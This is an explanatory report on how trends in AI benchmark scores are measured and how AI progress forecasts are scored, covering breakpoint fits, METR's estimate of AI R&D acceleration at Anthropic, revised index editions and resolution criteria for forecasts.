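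### Which models go into the line

Forecasters usually fit the trend only to frontier models, those that beat every earlier release. This keeps small, cheap models from lowering the trend line, but it also favours lucky scores. If scores have a typical error of 2 points, the higher score from two equally good models will be about 1 point too high on average, and the highest from ten will be about 3 points too high. If the number of leading developers grew from two to ten, the frontier would therefore rise by about 2 points even if nobody's models improved.

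Release schedules can matter more. In this invented example, a company's best internal system improves by 10 points a year throughout. The company releases its latest version every January for two years, then switches to monthly releases:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best internal system, yearly average | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| Best released system, yearly average | 40 | 50 | 64.6 | 74.6 |
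| Gain in released systems | | 10 | 14.6 | 10 |

The released systems seem to speed up in year 3 only because users no longer wait as long for each improvement. One of Epoch AI's methods avoids this by drawing a straight line from each record score to the next, instead of holding the old record until a new one arrives. Here that would give a gain of 10 points every year.

### Epoch AI's bend in 2024

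Epoch AI checked whether progress on its Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on one scale, had changed pace. The data covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the frontier's 17 data points. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 index points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, 1.85 times as fast.

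A line that is allowed to bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalise extra adjustable numbers. Lower scores are better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, against 48.8 and 50.4 for the straight one. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence for a bend, since a straight line through the same 17 points already explains about 94% of the variation, compared with 96.5% for the bent line.

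The comparison also counts the breakpoint as one extra number, which is probably too lenient when the fit could choose from 5,000 dates. Epoch AI partly addressed this by resampling the data 2,000 times. The bent line won about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. Resampling also gave these 90% intervals:

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
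| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for when it did or by how much. The whole interval for the date falls before September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. The method may be partly responsible. It fits two lines that must meet, so a sudden jump is fitted as a steeper slope, and the bend can fall before the jump. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

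Epoch AI put off comparing the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, which would also rise faster in later years but has no breakpoint.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader study that compared eight curves:

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | The rate never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models and other models each have their own level and rate |
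| Line with an optional break | The rate changes once, or not at all |
| Logarithmic speed-up | The rate keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | The gain grows as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | The rate rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | The score becomes infinite on a particular date |

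The study compared curves by how well they would have predicted later scores, rather than how well they fitted past ones. For the Capabilities Index, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the error in its predictions. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out, a method called expanding-window validation. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. Curves flexible enough to fit every fluctuation in past data usually do badly on this test.

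Epoch AI tried four sets of data points: the models that set records; the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best score available on each day; and daily scores read off straight lines between records. Its main conclusions were the same with all four.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines predicted these three best overall, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. A single straight line best predicted the fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML.

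The three measures that agree aren't fully independent. FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, for example, contribute to both the mathematics index and the main one. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, since no forecaster in June 2024 could have separated reasoning models from the rest before any had come out. Several other accelerating curves predicted each measure nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it can't pin down a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters a great deal to forecasters, because two straight lines imply steady progress from now on, while a hyperbola implies a singularity.

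WeirdML may be different because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in recent training. The reason may instead be its shallow slope, as the critic of the Capabilities Index argued. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could be hard to detect.

Epoch AI itself doubts that the speed-up is general. The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This makes it easy to train models in these subjects with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward correct answers. Progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check. The label "reasoning models" also covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more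 computing power spent on each answer.

Epoch AI repeated part of the analysis with data from 1 September 2026. Its line for reasoning models rises 14.2 points a year and its line for non-reasoning models rises 6.4, a ratio of 2.2. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was 4.7 points above the other, or almost nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. The ratio is higher than the earlier 1.85 largely because the non-reasoning rate is lower. The new analysis starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, while the earlier one started in December 2021 and included the large gains that led up to GPT-4. The later start and the other changes in method together lowered the non-reasoning rate by 23%.

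### Moving the breakpoint

The choice of breakpoint matters most when the suspected acceleration is recent. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index, called AECI, and its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares the slopes before and after a break. The later slope is 1.86 times the earlier one if the break is at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and 4.28 times if it is at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

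Opus 4.6 came out only about two months before Mythos Preview, so with the later break, the second slope mostly reflects one jump between two models. Suppose a company's models had been gaining 1 point a month, and a new model then gained 6 points in two months. Measured from the previous model, progress is 3 times as fast as before. But if we start from the model before that, which came out three months earlier and scored 3 points less, the gain is 9 points in five months, or 1.8 times as fast.

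A forecaster can guard against this by choosing the break date before looking at the scores, based on an outside event such as a company's engineers starting to use coding agents heavily. It also helps to require at least four or five models on each side of the break and to publish the ratio for every date that qualifies, so that readers can see if it runs from, say, 1.9 to 4.3.

### A safety rule that depends on a slope

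Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. A company can meet the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years of progress at the baseline rate in a single year. The baseline is the rate without significant help from AI, including the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

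METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup was 1.3 times or 3 times.

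The main public evidence on acceleration is AECI, which METR estimates has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the ratio is 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

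Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The full case may be stronger than the public one, but outsiders can see only a slope and METR's judgement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's team also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

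Some of the 1.9 comes from models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, and that the public models alone could look like a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. Including internal models is reasonable if the analyst dates every model the same way. Suppose a company finishes each model three months before releasing it, and two models released a year apart differ by 12 points. If the analyst dates the first by its release and the second by its completion, the gap shrinks to nine months and the measured rate rises from 12 points a year to 16, even though progress hasn't sped up.

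### One company or the whole frontier

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio dropped from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do.

After the METR report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread begun that year. OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled in 2024, when it introduced large-scale training for reasoning, and its models dominated the frontier for a while. Anthropic's rate of progress showed no such increase in 2024 but rose by a similar factor in late 2025. The rate for the frontier as a whole didn't double twice, to four times its earlier level. Anthropic's speedup might therefore be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, a year later, and have little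 to do with AI doing research.

Epoch AI's public scores fit this account fairly well, but they also show how much a single model can matter. Each row below uses only three points, so the ratios are rough. Anthropic's old rate runs from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, close to METR's baseline period. For all developers, it runs from Claude 3 Opus, which then held the record, to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. Rates are in index points per year:

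| Models | Measured up to | Old rate | New rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 13 August 2026, with Fable 5 still its best | 12.9 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| All developers | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's ratio rises from 1.3 to 1.7 in 12 days, then falls back to 1.4 after two months without a new record. The industry's frontier barely speeds up. METR's estimate is more reliable than any of these rows because it is based on many more models. But it covers only about a year after the break, so a few strong releases could still change it.

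The table can't show what caused the speed-up. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Its reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI are redacted, so readers can't tell whether they answer nostalgebraist's argument.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives revenue as an example. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025, and at a rate of 8x a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so the total accelerated as Anthropic became a larger share of it.

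### What a 20% change in the baseline does

The ratio depends as much on the old slope as on the new one. If the old rate is 10 points a year and the new one is 19, the ratio is METR's 1.9. Here the new rate stays at 19:

| Baseline | Old rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% slower | 8 | 2.4 |
| 5% slower | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| As estimated | 10 | 1.9 |
| 20% faster | 12 | 1.6 |

A 5% change is enough to bring the result to the threshold, and a 20% change moves it from clearly above the threshold to clearly below. Epoch AI's two estimates of the older rate, 8.3 and 6.4, differ by more than 20%.

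METR's baseline could be too high or too low for this purpose. If AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers in 2025, the rate without AI was lower and the true ratio is higher. But the policy also refers to the fastest sustained progress, which can be well above the average. On Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's best model gained 11.8 points in the eight months from June 2024 to February 2025, or 17 points a year, against an average of 13 for the whole period. With 17 as the baseline, the 1.7 in the earlier table becomes 1.3. That baseline is appropriate only if eight months is long enough to count as sustained.

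Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the METR report and the policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra's conclusion is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, since METR says the pace has roughly doubled and AI is probably the main reason. But we can't establish it from the public numbers. Even if the baseline is right, the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be well below 2.

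Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Models improve through both computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Experiments also need computing power, and in a simple model where experiments and labour matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up in algorithms, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times for labour, then raises the estimate to about 10 because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

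Squaring greatly magnifies errors in the slope. If algorithms provided half of the earlier progress, a ratio of 1.9 implies that labour is 7.8 times as productive, while a ratio of 1.4 implies 3.2 times. The forecast also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. If nostalgebraist is right about a one-off change of slope, progress would continue at the new rate without speeding up again.

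### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the report's private version implied a factor of 1.97. A baseline 1.5% lower would have raised it to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

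On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a revised filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the statements are compatible because the system card was about a single model and the filing was about where research is heading.

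Anthropic has good reason to let expectations count, because an acceleration shows up in the trend in test scores only after the research behind it has happened, and the company has acknowledged noticing one too late. If it had waited for a ratio whose whole interval was above 2, it might have waited many months. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

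Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A single high score could be the start of an acceleration or ordinary variation around a steady trend, and scores from later models are needed to tell which.

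The two companies' results don't contradict each other, because their indices use different tests. Outsiders can't refit either index. If discoveries are getting harder, researchers may need more and more help to keep the old pace, so a steady slope doesn't show that AI contributes nothing. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind seemed to give AI more credit in an interview that The News International reported in late November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

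### Publishing dated editions

Economists face a similar problem with national accounts. The US government publishes three estimates of a quarter's economic growth within a few months and revises them again in later years. Economists keep each version, which they call a vintage, so that they can distinguish changes in the economy from revisions to the estimates.

AI indices need the same treatment. In Epoch AI's December 2025 table, Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the September 2026 edition, GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 153.1. The intervals overlap heavily in both editions, so neither ranking is strong evidence that one model is better.

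By September, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5. A forecaster who compared the leaders across the two tables would report a gain of 8.5 points, but within the September edition the gain from Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5 is 9.4. The gains differ because Gemini's score was revised down by 0.9 points between the two editions.

Revisions can change the estimated growth rate for weaker models. Two of Meta's small models, LLaMA-7B from February 2023 and Llama 3.1-8B from July 2024, are 24 points apart in the December edition and 19 in the September one. This lowers the estimated rate of progress between them from 17 points a year to 14, almost entirely because LLaMA-7B's score rose. The change is probably due to the two editions covering different sets of models and tests. The gap between frontier models changed much less, with GPT-4 and GPT-5 24.2 points apart in December and 23.8 in September.

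Each edition should therefore have a date, the full table of scores, and a note of any change in method. Epoch AI provides much of this. When a reader suggested a better way to join its two lines, it recorded the correction, which moved the breakpoint by one day. Whoever maintains an index can also use the new edition to refit the trend to the old list of models before adding new ones. Any change in the slope at that stage comes from the revision rather than from new models, as did much of the fall in METR's doubling time from 165 days to 131. If Anthropic did this with AECI and the ratio rose from 1.97 to above 2, readers could see whether the rise came from a better model or from a change to an old score.

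## Scoring old forecasts against rescored systems

Dated editions also matter to forecasters, because a revised table can change whether a forecast came true. A forecast's resolution criteria set out what has to happen, by when and according to whose data. "AI will be much better at mathematics by 2027" has no such criteria, so its author can claim success almost whatever happens. "Epoch AI will report a FrontierMath score above 50% by the end of 2026" is much better, but it doesn't cover what to do if Epoch AI corrects the test in June.

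### A forecast of 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, but recent models seemed to be improving faster, so Cotra chose a higher median forecast of 24 hours. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40.

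The choice of trend mattered a lot. At METR's revised doubling time of 131 days, five hours in November 2025 would grow to about 42 hours by the end of 2026, above Cotra's 80th percentile.

By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with ten months of the year still to go. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR was less certain about an existing model than Cotra had been about the end of the year. Results on individual tasks were easier to interpret. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess for December was over 100 hours, if time horizons that long could still be measured.

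METR changed the measure in January, March and November 2026. In May it also warned about figures above 16 hours, which meant that the existing tasks could no longer settle a question about 24 hours.

If the "working week" in press reports on the November update means 40 hours, the record has passed Cotra's median and is close to the 80th percentile. In that case, the January forecast was too low, but not by a wide margin. The March guess is still unresolved, and how both are finally judged depends on whether a horizon measured on November's tasks counts.

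### What a correction does to a score

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance that a model's time horizon would be above 13 hours. METR first publishes an estimate of 14.5 hours, so the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. A correction like the one in March then lowers the estimate to 12 hours, and the score becomes (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 in either case, so a 17% drop in the estimate has taken the forecast from much better than a coin toss to much worse.

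The interval around the estimate is so wide that even the corrected verdict is doubtful. If the evidence leaves a 45% chance that the true horizon is above 13 hours, the expected score is 0.45 × 0.04 + 0.55 × 0.64, or 0.37. A question about METR's published estimate avoids this problem because it has a definite answer even when nobody knows the true horizon, but whoever writes the question still has to specify which published estimate counts.

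A single reversal matters less in a long record. Across 20 forecasts, changing one score from 0.04 to 0.64 raises the average by 0.03.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The forecasters included AI researchers, company leaders, the general public, Todd, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. These are some of the results:

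| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
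| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Three of Todd's own formal forecasts gave ranges that contained the outcome, and two missed by predicting slower progress than occurred. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

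A big reason for Todd's misses, especially the earlier ones, was that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Todd often forecast values halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. Other forecasters may have done the same. If so, their misses aren't independent, because that one mistake would have made their forecasts too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons.

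### Whether the FrontierMath forecast was really so wrong

FrontierMath changed between the forecast and the outcome. Todd joined the forecasting panel in August 2025, and Epoch AI released a corrected version of the test on 12 June 2026. Errors in the original limited the highest realistic score to about 57%, so the 94% must come from the corrected version.

A second forecast shows how much this matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent to a survey expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. The outcome was 40.7%. Epoch AI's conversion for old scores, dividing by 0.57, works for forecasts too:

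| | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Survey's forecast for the end of 2025 | 40% | About 70% |
| Outcome at the end of 2025 | 40.7% | About 71% |
| Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | 32% | About 56% |
| Outcome in September 2026 | About 54% | 94% |

Todd's forecast was too low by 22 points on the original test and 38 on the corrected one, rather than the 62 you get by subtracting 32 from 94. These figures are approximate, because the faulty problems may have been harder than the rest.

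The survey's forecast was almost exactly right on either version. But if someone reran the 2025 models on the corrected test and compared their 71% with the 40% forecast, the forecast would look 31 points too low. Progress would also look faster than it was. The best score would seem to have risen by 54 points in nine months, from 40% to 94%, but on the corrected scale it rose by about 23, from 71%.

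The survey also suggests that whether the claim about "almost everyone" holds depends on which forecasts you check. Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 points, but they overestimated SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the best score was 81%. They predicted 60% on OSWorld, which tests computer use. Epoch AI changed the recorded result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, which doubled the forecast's error.

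Forecasts are even harder to score when the test keeps changing. LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, regularly gets new questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% on its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the questions from the third quarter of 2025. Todd's figure for the end of 2025 is 53%. Both figures are well above the median forecast for 2026, but whether a forecast of 40% had already been exceeded depends on which figure is used.

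### Turning a scenario into one speed

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, compares the pace of real events with the scenario's and expresses the result as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long.

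OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April, and the scenario predicted that a leading company would reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so the increase took six months instead of two, and the multiplier is about a third. Its revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at roughly $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

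The overall estimate was that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. It came from combining the results within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then across categories, which gave figures from 58% to 66%. Giving every prediction equal weight instead produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

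For example, suppose seven predictions about computing power each have a multiplier of 1, and eight predictions, two in each of four other categories, each have a multiplier of 0.5. The average over predictions is 0.73, but the average over the five categories is 0.6.

This choice changes the forecast. The scenario's year of rapid takeoff runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from 25 to 39 months and end in mid-2028, a year earlier than at 65%. The stated reason for averaging over categories is sensible, since most of the forecast's uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power can achieve. It would be more convincing if the method had been chosen when the scenario was published.

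Time horizons caused a different problem, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, but 1.04 times as fast as the curve the authors' model should have produced. The authors were right to report both figures. The first tests the published forecast, since readers in 2025 could see only the published curve, while the second is a better test of the model behind it.

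New evidence also changed one prediction's starting point, which was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. After METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, AI Futures Project concluded that the scenario's estimate had been too high. By late 2025, it thought the speed-up had reached about the level it had originally estimated for early 2025.

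Suppose the scenario predicted that the speed-up would rise from 10% to 30% over a period, and later evidence shows that it rose from 0% to 10%. Measured from the original starting point of 10%, there has been no progress. Measured from the corrected starting point of 0%, the speed-up has grown by 10 points instead of 20, which is half the predicted pace. The original starting point is the right one for judging the predicted level, and the corrected one is right for judging the predicted rate.

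Other graders have scored *AI 2027* more favorably. *Checking in on AI-2027* put progress only about a month behind the scenario in autumn 2025. It credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% on SWE-bench Verified, whereas the *AI 2027* team used 74.5%. The scenario had predicted 85%, so using the higher score roughly halves the miss. By October 2026, Todd was citing a later update that put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which would make *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts in that comparison.

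### A tournament with more than AI in it

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022 to forecast threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Four were about AI tests, and these are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

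| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were badly wrong. If their predictions were treated as simple yes-or-no forecasts, the average Brier score would be about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

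But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50, so the superforecasters were closer. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Someone who reported only the AI questions would conclude that experts are better forecasters, but might conclude the opposite from the climate questions alone.

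Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did better than individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median did slightly better than assuming no change, but not better than extending the trend.

Accuracy on these questions also had no clear relationship with people's estimates of existential risk. So far, then, a forecaster's success at predicting AI test results is weak evidence that their estimate of that risk is right.

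### Marking Ray Kurzweil

These forecasts all contained numbers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many looser predictions about 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he marked 108 of them himself and found 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", a success rate of 94%. In another count, he judged 127 out of 147 correct, or 86%.

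Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had nine volunteers rate statements from the book on a five-point scale from true to false, and got very different results. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and couldn't decide about the rest. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated 30% true and 57% false.

The procedure was careful. According to Armstrong's companion post, the book's predictions were split into 172 statements, and each of the nine volunteers received them in a different random order. Kurzweil's predictions had two extra years, until 2011, to come true. The volunteers had to interpret words like "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have. They could not give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt or mark a prediction down for seeming obvious in hindsight.

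Even so, the marks depended on how Armstrong divided up the text. Kurzweil predicted that cars would use intelligent roads for long-distance travel while local roads stayed mostly conventional. This is one miss and one hit if counted as two predictions, but a single miss if counted as one. The different totals of 108, 147 and 172 show how much freedom a grader has in dividing the text.

Kurzweil may also have known about technologies that the volunteers hadn't heard of, or believed that some were more widespread than they were. One reader suggested showing them his arguments to see how many marks they would change, which would help separate disagreements due to missing facts from those due to different standards. The marks don't show whether he was a good forecaster, because nobody had a comparable set of predictions made by other people in 1999. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous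 AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later included the book among five case studies.

Independent assessors disagree with one another too. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) followed up on 105 predictions from the same book. The standard deviation of the marks for each prediction averaged 0.97 on the five-point scale, which is about the spread of the marks 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If assessors had used all five marks equally often, it would have been about 1.4. They agreed completely on some predictions, but the standard deviation for the most disputed one was 1.7, which means that many of them chose opposite ends of the scale. With that much disagreement, a forecaster could get a favorable result by choosing the assessor afterwards.

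### Rules for settling a forecast

The basic rule is to settle a forecast by the words and the edition of the data named at the time. If the measure changes later, the scorer can report the new result separately, as AI Futures Project did with its two curves. This is how the criteria for a forecast might look:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The longest 50% time horizon is above 200 hours |
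| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| Data | METR's central estimate, whatever its interval |
| Edition | METR's tasks of November 2026 |
| If METR corrects an error | Use the last estimate published by the deadline |
| If METR replaces the tasks | Use the last estimate on the old tasks, and report the new one separately |
| Judge | A named person who has made no forecast on the question and doesn't work at METR |

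The source of the data matters as much as the edition. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems, while Epoch AI's own test found 11%. A forecast of "above 20%" would have been correct by OpenAI's figure but not by Epoch AI's.

Naming the judge in advance helps even when the criterion is vague. One question in the 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Bostrom may be strict or generous, but forecasters can't switch to a more convenient judge later. Cotra now works at METR, which publishes the horizons used to settle the 24-hour forecast. There is no sign that this affected anything, but an outside judge would remove the possible conflict of interest.

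Scorers also need to include every forecast in the set. The annual State of AI Report has graded all 69 of the predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits get half credit, and 59% if partial hits are left out. Readers can work out all three rates because the full counts are public.

It helps if forecasters commit to a balanced set of predictions at the start. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews ten predictions for the year in five areas, including mathematics and video. Each area had one task with about an 80% chance of success and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, roughly four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should succeed, and the expected Brier score is 0.16. The author scored the predictions in August with help from AI models.

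### When to depart from the letter

Scoring a forecast by its exact wording can give an absurd result when the test turns out to be broken. Suppose someone in 2025 gave a 90% chance that a model would score above 60% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Faulty answers made this practically impossible on the original test, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81. On the corrected test it came true, so it gets 0.01. The question was meant to be about mathematical ability, and the forecaster was right about that.

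The harsher score still has some merit. A forecaster who said 30% because they suspected the answer key was full of mistakes understood the question better than one who assumed the key was correct. Anyone who chooses the corrected test also already knows which forecasters it will help.

The exception should therefore be narrow. It makes sense when an error made an outcome impossible or the publisher has withdrawn the results a question relied on, but not just because a newer test is better. A judge who hasn't seen the forecasts should decide whether the fault is serious enough and apply that decision to every question that uses the test. Epoch AI has kept the original version of FrontierMath available, so a scorer can report the result on both versions.

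Cancelling a question is another option, but it can also inflate a forecaster's score. Suppose a forecaster has 12 hits and 8 misses, a success rate of 60%. If the forecaster looks for faulty tests only among the misses and cancels 4 of them, the rate rises to 75%. Had the forecaster checked the hits as well, 6 of those might also have been cancelled, which would bring the rate back to 60%.
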